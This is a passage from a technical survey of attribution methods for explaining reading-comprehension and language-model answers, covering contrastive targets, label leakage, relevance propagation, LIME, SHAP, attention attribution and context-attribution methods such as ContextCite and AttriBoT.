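Suppose the model wrongly chose A, with a lead of 0.5 over the correct answer, D. An explanation of D's logit still gives "everywhere" a score of 1.5, so the model responded to the right evidence, but not strongly enough. If "everywhere" had scored close to zero, we could reasonably suspect that the model had missed it. Explaining the correct answer's logit is useful for diagnosing errors like this, especially when people have marked the words that justify that answer.

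The same explanation can't show why the model chose A. It gives "vapour" a score of 0, although deleting that word would lower A's logit by 1.2 and make the model choose D. Explaining A's logit would show the effect of "vapour", but it would also highlight "water". Explaining the gap between A's and D's logits accounts for the error most directly, giving 1.2 to "vapour", 0 to "water" and −0.7 to "everywhere".

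Using the ground truth as the attribution target can also make a model seem to rely more on its input when it performs well. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) had a diffusion language model write the missing third sentence of a five-sentence story. Such models start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. The researchers compared the total attribution on the rest of the story with the new sentence's quality, measured by its overlap with the original. The correlation over all steps was 0.197 when the target was the original sentence, but 0.013 when it was the model's own sentence. For the model's own sentence, a relationship did emerge late in the process.

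They hypothesize that the original receives stronger gradients simply because a good sentence resembles it. The same could happen on RACE, so comparing D's scores on correct and incorrect answers may partly measure how close the model came to choosing D.

Explaining the correct answer also requires an answer key. Someone using the model on new questions doesn't have one, so they can only explain the candidate the model chose, either alone or compared with the other candidates.

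### Evidence for every candidate

One could avoid choosing a single candidate by explaining all of them. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, did this for RACE and for DREAM, a similar test with dialogues and three candidates per question. For each candidate, a program called an evidence agent looks for the passage sentence that would best convince a trained reading model, the judge, of that candidate. If $E$ is the evidence chosen so far, the agent for candidate $i$ adds the sentence

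$$\arg\max_{s} \; p(i \mid E \cup \{s\}, Q, A)$$

where $Q$ is the question and $A$ the list of candidates. Some agents try every sentence on the judge. Others are models that learn to predict the judge's reaction.

For one DREAM dialogue about how people and machines might change, the question is what the speakers are discussing. For each of the three candidate answers, an agent found a sentence that by itself made the judge more than 99% confident in that answer. Each sentence would pass a sufficiency test for its own answer, so a convincing sentence for the chosen answer is weak evidence of why the model chose it. But the judge was trained on whole passages, so its confidence on a single sentence may not reflect how it answers from the full dialogue.

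People were also susceptible. Perez and colleagues showed them a RACE question, its candidates and one sentence in place of the passage. These are the results for the most convincing agent:

| The agent supports | Chose its candidate without a sentence | Chose it after reading the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 52.5% | 74.6% |
| a wrong answer | 15.8% | 31.1% |

One selected sentence roughly doubled how often people chose a wrong answer. Sentences selected by people had almost the same effect (75.1% and 30.4%). Exam writers deliberately make distractors plausible, so it isn't surprising that the passage contains some support for most of them.

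The most convincing agent predicted the judge's reaction. People chose the candidate it supported 42.0% of the time overall, compared with 38.4% for an agent that queried the same judge directly. Perez and colleagues suggest that a direct search sometimes finds sentences that exploit a quirk of the judge. Those sentences are poor evidence for a human reader, but someone trying to explain the judge would want to know about them.

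When people saw the evidence for all four candidates together, they answered up to 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly from about 3 of the passage's 18 sentences, compared with 82.3% from the whole passage. Seeing evidence for every candidate evidently helps, but the agents that selected the evidence for the 73.2% result only compared the words of each sentence and candidate. With evidence from agents based on BERT, people got between 65.7% and 72.4% right on RACE, though one of these agents did best on DREAM. Useful evidence for each candidate therefore needn't reveal anything about how a reading model works.

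### Explanations that leak their label

Highlighting only the words that support one candidate makes that candidate look more likely than it is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage when the explained class is the true one. In their example, a model estimates a 55% chance of readmission from a hospital discharge summary containing the phrase "denies chest pain". An explanation for readmission might leave out "denies" because it counts against readmission, and the remaining words could make the chance look like 80%.

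They prove that such an explanation can predict the true label better than the full input can. If $F$ is the true distribution of labels and $x_{\text{top}}$ contains the highest-scoring parts of the input, there are methods and datasets for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is possible because the method used the label $y$ to choose which parts to keep. A method that explains the predicted class instead has no information beyond the input, so it can't beat the full input on average. It can still make the predicted class look too certain in individual cases.

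Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on heart signals, eye scans and discharge summaries. They trained a model on inputs with parts masked at random, then kept only the top-scoring parts and measured the likelihood the model gave the true label. On all three datasets, many methods that explained the true label produced a higher likelihood with part of the input than with all of it. Label leakage seems to be the main cause, rather than the model handling short inputs better, because the increase was much smaller for methods that don't use the label.

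A sufficiency test on RACE has the same flaw if it uses explanations of the correct candidate. The highlighted words may lead a model, or a person, to D because the method had been given the answer when it left out "vapour". The people who graded the filter's highlights saw explanations of the correct candidate.

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose scoring words by how well they preserve the probabilities of all the classes. They value a subset $s$ of the input by

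$$v(s) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_s)\big)$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the subset gives the same probabilities as the full input. They then credit each word with its average effect on this value when it joins different subsets. If the model gives D 0.55 and A 0.40, a good explanation under this measure has to leave A at about 0.40 and so has to include some of A's evidence.

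This worked less well for text than for the other data. With the predicted class as the target, LIME scored −0.614 on the discharge summaries and the better of the two new methods scored −0.618 (higher is better), a difference within the margin of error. The new scores also don't show which candidate a word supports. For that, Jethani and colleagues recommend looking at the explanations for all the classes, though they doubt people can realistically combine so many. With four candidates, a table of signed scores seems manageable for a few important words, but not for a whole passage.

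### Tracing a wrong token back to the prompt

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive attribution to mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. It attributes the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better one, so a positive score means that a word pushed the model towards the error. The tasks were following instructions, using tools over many steps, mathematics and programming, but not reading comprehension.

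They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit gap at the output and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input words. Suppose a unit $j$ adds up inputs $a_i$ multiplied by weights $w_{ij}$. In the simplest version, each input receives a share of the unit's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to its part of the sum, and an input that feeds several units adds up its shares:

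$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_m a_m w_{mj}} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit's sum of 2, and the unit has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2, which still add up to 4.

Transformers also contain steps that are not simple sums, such as the softmax that produces attention weights and the multiplication of those weights by the value vectors. AttnLRP, the variant that Tan and colleagues chose, has special rules for these steps, at the cost of no longer preserving the total exactly. In practice, a single backward pass with modified derivatives computes the scores. For the vector $h$ at a position and the logit gap $\Delta$, the relevance is approximately

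$$h \odot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial h}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives the position one signed score. The attention weights still affect the result, but only together with everything else between the word and the two logits.

Finding two tokens to compare was difficult. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token in an answer, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. Replacing that token with an alternative token then had to lead the model to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, so the model assigned it at least 2.7 times the probability.

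| Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair | Share dropped for lack of an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| Tool use (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The paper's figures aren't entirely consistent. For IFEval, dropping cases for the listed reasons leaves 13.5% of the failures, not 20.8%. By either figure, most failures had no usable pair, so the findings may not apply to them.

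Multiple-choice reading avoids most of this difficulty because the answer key supplies the alternative. If a model answers immediately with a letter, almost every mistake provides a chosen letter and a correct letter to compare. If it reasons in writing first, it may have settled on an answer long before it gives the letter. The difference between the two letters' scores would then be attributed mostly to the model's own reasoning rather than the passage.

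Where a pair existed, the heatmap of input words usually showed what Tan and colleagues considered a sign of the problem, except in mathematics, where many errors remained unexplained even after they traced the relevance between layers. The most common pattern was too little relevance on words that mattered. For example, one prompt asks for a travel plan in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in a model with 4 billion parameters. The other pattern, often combined with the first, was too much relevance on words that should not have mattered.

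These labels require judging how much relevance a word should have. Two annotators choosing among three categories at first agreed on the pattern in only 38.9% of the IFEval cases they compared. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83.3% of a set of programming cases. The common patterns are therefore plausible, but their exact shares depend heavily on how the annotators defined them.

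A masking test gives firmer evidence that the scores reflect the model's behaviour. On 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 of AttnLRP's top-ranked tokens made the model abandon the wrong token, compared with 2.0 for an older variant of relevance propagation and 3.7 for a plain gradient. The test didn't require the model to switch to the right token and included no random ranking for comparison, but AttnLRP was clearly better than the gradient at finding words that kept the error in place.

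Tan and colleagues also tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten words that contributed most to the error stayed the same. The choice of alternative therefore affects the explanation, but in these cases much of the explanation was about why the model favoured the wrong token in general.

They interpret the increasingly negative relevance in larger models as evidence of genuine improvement. Some of that change follows from the method, because the scores roughly add up to the logit gap, which has to become negative when a larger model prefers the right token. The distribution of the change across words is more informative. For example, there is a clear shift on the words that state the instruction.

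### Right facts, wrong option

Aswal and Hudelot used a contrastive target on a task closer to reading comprehension. Each prompt lists made-up facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus", some of them distractors, and asks which of two options is true of a character. Answering requires following a chain of two to five facts. Their 355-million-parameter model is a version of the one that completed stories, trained further on this task.

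For each prompt token $i$, they computed integrated gradients for the correct answer sentence and for the same sentence with the wrong option, then subtracted:

$$d_i = a_i(\text{correct sentence}) - a_i(\text{wrong sentence})$$

The sentences differ only in the option, so the contributions of words that support the rest of the sentence mostly cancel. When the model answers incorrectly, the researchers reverse the sign if they want positive scores to mean support for the answer it gave.

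Aswal and Hudelot then measured how much of the positive score fell on the facts in the correct chain. This share exceeded chance by 0.150 on 286 correct answers and by 0.138 on 69 wrong ones, and the difference was not significant. They conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it answers wrongly, so its errors come from how it uses them. They excluded another 145 answers that named the wrong character or something outside the two options, so the conclusion does not cover those errors.

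The choice of target makes the conclusion less certain. The paper defines the share with the unreversed score, and it isn't clear whether the comparison reverses the sign for wrong answers. If it doesn't, the result for wrong answers shows which facts supported the correct option, not which facts led the model to the wrong one. A model could produce this result without following the chain, because the last fact names the correct option, and matching that name would be enough to give that fact a high score. On correct answers, the scores did rise along the chain towards the last fact. Deleting an earlier fact, which names neither option, would better test whether the model followed the chain.

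## Predicting how a model reacts when facts in the passage change

In an example from Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), a RoBERTa reading model is asked whether two films are both documentaries. The passage says they are, and the model correctly answers yes. It still answers yes when the researchers change either or both occurrences of "documentary" to "romance". The model therefore doesn't seem to have compared the two words, although their high integrated gradients scores suggested that it had.

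Their study, *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, assumes that people read a highlight as a prediction: if this word were different, the answer might be too. Ye and colleagues want explanations to support such predictions for edits that could occur in real text. (They admit that a romance about smoking, which their edit produces, is unlikely.)

The high scores for "documentary" may still be correct. If "yes" leads "no" by 5 and the two words together contribute 2 to that lead, removing them would leave the answer unchanged. Attribution methods also usually compare a word with a blank, whereas this edit compares it with "romance". A method can therefore measure a word's influence on a score correctly and still mislead readers about what would change the answer.

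### From scores to predictions

Ye and colleagues state a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares the properties the question asks about. They then edit the passage to test the hypothesis and record whether the model's answer changes. They try to predict that outcome from the attribution scores for the unedited passage alone. This is a simulatability test in which a simple rule makes the prediction instead of a person. The rule adds up the scores of the words the hypothesis concerns and compares the total with a threshold.

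Ye and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions. The first contains yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia in which many questions require facts from two paragraphs. One asks whether Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany. The passage describes Walter as a German physicist and Eyharts as a general in the French Air Force. Putting "French" or "German" in each place gives four versions of the passage. If the answer changes in at least one of them, they conclude that the model compares the properties. This test is lenient, because a model that used only Eyharts's nationality would also pass. The rule predicts a change when the property words have a high total score.

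The second set contains HotpotQA's bridge questions, where the reader has to identify one thing to find another. The main part of one question is "What government position is held by the woman", and the rest specifies which woman. When Ye and colleagues added a sentence about Hillary Clinton serving as secretary of state, the model changed its answer to "United States secretary", apparently because it ignored the part of the question that identifies the woman. The rule uses the main part's share of the whole question's score. If that share is high, it predicts that an added sentence will change the model's answer.

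The third set uses Jia and Liang's attacks on SQuAD, which add a sentence that resembles an answer. Here the rule adds up the scores of names and numbers in the question, such as "Florida" and "50". A high total predicts that the model will resist every attack on that question.

The SQuAD set has 276 unedited examples, but the two HotpotQA sets have only 50 each, because Ye and colleagues wrote the edits by hand. They went through 61 yes/no questions to get 50, skipping those where the property wasn't explicit in the passage. The edits changed the model's answer on 52% of the yes/no questions and 56% of the bridge questions.

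### Scores for single words

Four of the methods they compared give every word its own score. One is integrated gradients. Another is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME removes random sets of words from the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the output from which words are present. The fit minimises

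$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the original model's output for copy $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the full text. Each word's coefficient in $g$ is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately, so the target is always one particular answer. They also warn that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a linear explanation may not be faithful.

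LIME's weights $\pi(z)$ are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived weights that give the scores certain desirable properties, such as adding up to the change in the output. For a text of $M$ words and a copy that keeps $|z|$ of them, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

With four words, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two gets 0.125. This method, called SHAP, approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which is a word's average effect when words are added to the input one at a time in random order.

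Like integrated gradients, SHAP can't distinguish repeated evidence from facts that are only useful together. SHAP averages each statement's contribution over every order in which the statements could be added to the input. If a passage states the answer twice, the statement added first gets the credit, and if the question requires two facts, the credit goes to the one added second. Each statement comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so it averages 0.5 in both cases.

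The fourth method is DiffMask, from De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. It trains small networks to decide, from the model's hidden states, which input words to mask. In simplified form, the training solves

$$\min \; \text{number of words kept} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big(f(x), f(\hat{x})\big) \le m$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the masked input, $D$ measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and $m$ is the permitted change.

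One could instead search each passage for the smallest set of words that preserves the answer. De Cao and colleagues object that the model may still have used a word that can be removed without changing the answer, a problem they call hindsight bias. In their example, they ask a BERT model where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The search keeps almost nothing except the answer, "Stanford University", and discards even the question. The model then picks the only span left, but that isn't how it found the answer in the full passage. Their method, DiffMask, also keeps the question, the mentions of practice in both sentences, and the names of other places that could have been the answer. It can't discard the Santa Clara Marriott, where the Broncos stayed, until layers 13 to 16 of the model's 24.

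This shows more fully which answers were candidates. But so many words get high scores that it is harder to tell which ones would change the answer if they were altered. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why DiffMask did poorly in their yes/no test.

### Scores for pairs of words

In sentiment classification, "awful" supports a negative label largely by itself, but in reading comprehension, "German" supports "yes" only because the question asks about Germany. If the question asked about France, "German" would support "no". Ye and colleagues therefore also tested methods that score pairs of words.

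Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, first detects which words interact. For words $i$ and $j$, it computes

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{only } i) - f(\text{only } j) + f(\text{neither})$$

once with all the other words present and once with all of them missing. If the two words contribute independently, the result is zero. For two facts that are both required, it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. For two statements that each give the answer, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. This is precisely the distinction that single-word scores miss, but Archipelago squares the result to measure the strength of the interaction, which removes the sign.

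Archipelago scores a set of interacting words by masking all the others and measuring how far the output rises above its value for an empty input. Ye and colleagues point out that this can reduce a reading question to nonsense, for example by leaving only "German" and "Germany", which do not form a question.

Attention attribution avoids removing words. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the word embeddings. If $A_h$ holds the weights of head $h$ and $F$ is the target, the scores are

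$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

Hao and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the average gradient of the target with respect to that weight, as the weights increase from zero to their actual values. They approximate this average using 20 points. Using only the gradient at the actual values would give the product of weight and gradient that Serrano and Smith used for ranking.

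In one example from Hao and colleagues, a BERT model decides whether two sentences contradict each other. The separator tokens have large attention weights in one head but get little attribution. The highest attribution scores go to links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution in every layer made accuracy drop very sharply, while removing heads by average attention weight had less effect. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because Hao and colleagues computed it for the correct label, and removing the heads that most support that label should hurt accuracy.

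Ye and colleagues think the method goes wrong when it scales the weights in all layers together. A model normally computes its later attention weights from the output of earlier layers. Forcing every layer to, say, half its usual weights breaks that dependence and may distort the gradients. They therefore scale one layer $i$ at a time and let the model compute the others as usual:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_i) = A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/i}(\alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\, d\alpha$$

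The score for a pair of tokens is the sum over all heads and layers.

As a simplified case, suppose a word can affect the answer only through a chain of links, one in each of $n$ layers, and the target is the product of their weights, all equal to 1. When all layers are scaled together by $\alpha$, each link's gradient is $\alpha^{n-1}$, which averages $1/n$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so the chain's scores add up to 1. When only one layer is scaled at a time, the gradient stays at 1, so each link scores 1 and the chain's scores add up to $n$. Layer-by-layer scoring therefore gives more credit to information that passes through several steps, which could suit comparisons between paragraphs, but the scores no longer add up to a single change in the target.

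The correction may be a smaller change than it seems, because Hao and colleagues may have intended the layer-by-layer version. They state their formula for the heads of one layer and describe its starting point as having no attention "in a layer".

### How good the predictions were

The table gives the percentage of examples for which each method correctly predicted the model's behaviour. The method in the first row always predicts the more common outcome, and the method in the second uses the model's confidence in its original answer.

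| Method | Yes/no | Bridge | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution, all layers together | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Attention attribution, layer by layer | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

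With 50 examples, each one counts for two percentage points. Layer-by-layer attribution correctly predicted 42 of the yes/no outcomes, compared with 36 for the best single-word methods. On bridge questions it predicted 39, one more than SHAP.

All these figures are also somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same examples used to measure it. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so guessing gives 50%. On yes/no questions, the model's confidence has an AUC of 49.8%, but it still reached 64% accuracy with the best threshold.

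Measured by AUC, layer-by-layer attribution clearly led on the yes/no questions, with 87.9% against 75.2% for integrated gradients. On bridge questions it scored 81.7%, which isn't significantly better than SHAP, integrated gradients or uncorrected attention attribution. On SQuAD it was significantly better than every single-word method, but the uncorrected version scored slightly higher, at 72.5% against 72.1%. The evidence for the correction itself therefore comes from 50 yes/no questions.

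As Ye and colleagues describe them, none of the methods explains the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which would be the obvious contrastive target for a yes/no question. Comparing the property words' effect on this gap with its size might predict a change of answer better than the words' total attribution alone.

### Whether the pairs themselves helped

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attribution suits reading comprehension better than single-word attribution does. The accuracies only partly support this, because Archipelago also scores pairs and did worse than LIME and SHAP on all three sets.

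The prediction rule also discards most of what makes the scores pairwise. For a set $P$ of property words, it adds up every pair that includes at least one of them:

$$f = \sum_{i \in P \,\text{or}\, j \in P} s_{ij}$$

The total doesn't depend on which words "German" is paired with, so a strong link to "Germany" in the question counts the same as a strong link to a nearby comma. The tests therefore suggest that attributing through attention links can give better totals for words than attributing to their embeddings, but they don't show whether knowing which words are paired helps. A rule that counted only links between the property words and the question, or between the two property words, would have tested this more directly.

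The question about the government position is the best argument for showing pairs. Its strongest link is between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador". A single-word heatmap could highlight the same words without showing that the model had connected them. The link suggests that the model matched a job title to the first half of the question, and the sentence about Clinton confirmed that such a match was enough to produce a wrong answer. But the words at either end of a link are approximate labels, because positions in later layers correspond only loosely to words.

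A later paper, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer phrases on inference and fact-checking tasks. The methods tested included layer-by-layer attention attribution, and the researchers gave every type of explanation the same number of distinct words to make the comparison fair. Single words did best on comprehensiveness, while pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency and most helped a second model imitate the first. Both tasks involve matching one text against another, as reading questions do, so the mixed result is a reason not to replace single-word scores altogether.

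### The order of the paragraphs

Ye and colleagues also shuffled the paragraphs of a passage, which often changed the model's answer. They suspect that the model had learned where answers tend to appear, such as in the first paragraph. None of the attribution methods could reveal this, because they assign credit to words or pairs of words, and shuffling doesn't change the words within each paragraph.

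Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, address a related gap in layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Tan and colleagues used to trace wrong tokens back to the prompt. A transformer needs added information about each token's position, since attention alone takes no account of word order. In the simplest design, the model adds a position vector $P_i$ to the word's embedding $E_i$. Earlier versions of relevance propagation gave no credit to the position. The new rule divides the relevance $R(z_i)$ of the sum between the two, coordinate by coordinate:

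$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\, R(z_i)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the word contributes 0.3 to a coordinate, the position contributes 0.1, and the coordinate's relevance is 4, about 1 of that relevance goes to the position. Bakish and colleagues have a separate rule for models such as LLaMA, which encode position by rotating the query and key vectors. They report better results than AttnLRP on text and images.

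Their final heatmap still wouldn't show that the model favors the first paragraph, because it drops negative contributions and adds each token's position relevance to its word relevance, leaving one number per token. Displaying the position scores separately would show that position mattered, but not which paragraph order would change the answer. Shuffling the paragraphs and rerunning the model tests that directly.

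### Whether models use the words that correct reasoning needs

A model can pass Ye and colleagues' yes/no test without reasoning correctly. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) specified which words a careful reader would need and checked whether attribution methods highlighted them. It tested five BERT-family models of different sizes on two skills, comparing values and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

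One comparison question asks which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932). Changing "earlier" to "later" reverses the correct answer. The pronoun edits added sentences that made a different person the right answer. The largest model, a version of RoBERTa, scored an F1 of 98.9 on the edited comparison questions, compared with 99.4 before the edit. On pronoun questions, its F1 fell from 92.0 to 70.7, and the smallest BERT's fell from 67.2 to 29.4. The models therefore seem to respond to comparison words, but often don't resolve pronouns as a careful reader would.

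Ray Choudhury and colleagues then measured how often the comparison word scored significantly higher than the question's other words, excluding verbs and the things being compared. They scored the words using integrated gradients and leave-one-out ablation with a mask token.

| Model | F1 on edited comparison questions | Comparison word stands out, integrated gradients (%) | Comparison word stands out, ablation (%) |
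|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 98.9 | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT, large | 93.1 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT, base | 91.8 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT, medium | 96.5 | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT, small | 45.3 | 86.3 | 16.3 |

They define these percentages as shares of all the questions, counting only cases where the model also answers both versions correctly. But the smallest model has a share of 86.3% even though it answered fewer than half of the edited questions correctly, so they can't have calculated the percentages that way. They presumably divided by the number of questions that the model got right both times.

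If so, the result counts against integrated gradients. Only the comparison word changed between the two versions, so a model that answers both correctly must be using it. Yet for the two largest models, integrated gradients singled it out only about a third of the time. The test is fairly weak, since it compares one or two words with a handful of others. The researchers also took the norm of each word's scores, which discards the sign. They chose the norm because, with random groups of words, it produced false positives in only 5 to 7% of cases, compared with 11 to 29% for the alternatives.

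Ablation has the opposite problem with the smallest model. "Earlier", "first" and "older" were 2.1 times as frequent in the training questions as all the other comparison words. The smallest model got 87% of the questions with these three words exactly right, but only 28% of the rest. If it treats a masked comparison word as "earlier" by default, masking "earlier" will change little, even though replacing it with "later" can change the answer.

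Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations for the results of integrated gradients. The method may fail to capture how the larger models reach their answers. Alternatively, it may be faithful, and the small model performs badly because it relies heavily on a few frequent words. In the second case, a high score on "earlier" would be a sign that a model is poor at reading comprehension.

Even the large models had learned less about comparison than their scores suggest. When the researchers replaced the comparison words with opposites that never appeared in the training questions, RoBERTa's F1 fell to 77.2 and BERT-base's fell to 58.1. A heatmap that highlights "earlier" doesn't show whether the model understands the comparison or has only learned what to do with that word.

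## Removing parts of the passage to explain a language model's answer

Ye and colleagues had to write many of their edits by hand. Deleting text avoids that work, and researchers now often do it to explain how a large language model used a document in its prompt. They usually delete whole sentences or paragraphs instead of individual words, because the documents can be long and each deletion requires another run of the model.

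### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this task context attribution. They look for the sentences that led the model to its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. These aren't necessarily the sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, the passage may not support that answer at all, but deleting the misread sentence should still change the answer.

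Their method, ContextCite, is roughly LIME for sentences, with every altered copy counting equally. It keeps or deletes each sentence with equal chances and fits the log-odds of the original answer, which has probability $p(v)$ given what is left:

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score.

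Suppose a short version of Alice's story has three sentences: her excuse about money, her agreement with Tom to mark the envelope, and the meaning of the signs. The model answers D, that she already knew what was in the letter. With three sentences, one can try all eight combinations. These numbers are invented:

| Sentences kept | Probability of D | Log-odds | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | −2 | −2.25 |
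| excuse | 0.05 | −3 | −3.25 |
| agreement | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| signs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| excuse, agreement | 0.27 | −1 | −0.75 |
| excuse, signs | 0.27 | −1 | −0.75 |
| agreement, signs | 0.95 | 3 | 2.75 |
| all three | 0.88 | 2 | 1.75 |

When every combination appears once, the best weight for a sentence is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. For the agreement, that is 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5. The signs also get 2.5, and the excuse gets −1, so it counts against D. With $b = -2.25$, the linear model misses every value by 0.25, because the agreement and the signs together raise the log-odds by more than the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out on the same log-odds gives each of them 2 − (−1) = 3, because it removes each one only while the other is present.

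ContextCite also adds a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, which sets small weights to exactly zero, so it can score many sentences with few deletions. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for an article of 98 sentences. The number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

The log-odds are a good choice for multiple-choice questions. If only D and A are likely answers, then $1 - p_D$ is nearly $p_A$, and the log-odds of D are nearly the gap between the two logits. ContextCite's scores for D are then contrastive, meaning they measure how much each part of the passage favors D over A. Unlike scores for the log-probability, they don't shrink as the model becomes certain of its answer. For a long written answer, $p$ is tiny, so the log-odds almost equal the log-probability.

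Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores on questions about Wikipedia text and on news summaries. They deleted the top-scoring sentences and also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both tests. One alternative, raw attention averaged over heads and summed over layers, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a heatmap of attention weights may work for one model but not another.

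Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored single words, on a reading dataset with many questions about numbers. These scores predicted the effects of deletions less well than sentence scores did. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Sentences can depend on each other too. In their example, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

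### What leave-one-out costs

Leave-one-out is easier to interpret, but a passage with $n$ parts requires $n + 1$ runs of the model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce this cost in three ways:

- They reuse computation. When sentence 50 is missing, the model's internal keys and values for the first 49 sentences are unchanged. Storing them saves about half the work in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
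- They delete whole paragraphs first, then single sentences within the paragraphs that mattered. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- They use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. The scores of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model at 0.88.

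Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so that it takes less time than generating the answer. But Liu and colleagues judge the shortcuts by how well they reproduce the large model's leave-one-out scores, so AttriBoT shares any fault in leave-one-out. The small model may also mislead when the large one has memorized a fact that the small one hasn't, because the small model then depends on a sentence that the large one could answer without.

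In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ask how many runs are necessary in principle. They let each part of the prompt fade out gradually, by masking attention to it, with $w_i = 0$ for fully present and $w_i = 1$ for gone. If $\phi$ is the answer's log-probability, the value after removing part $i$ is

$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots$$

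with all derivatives taken at the full prompt. One backward pass gives the first derivatives for every part at once. The algorithm estimates the later terms from derivatives in random directions, and computes the few parts with the least certain estimates exactly. If the later terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, then reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of runs proportional to

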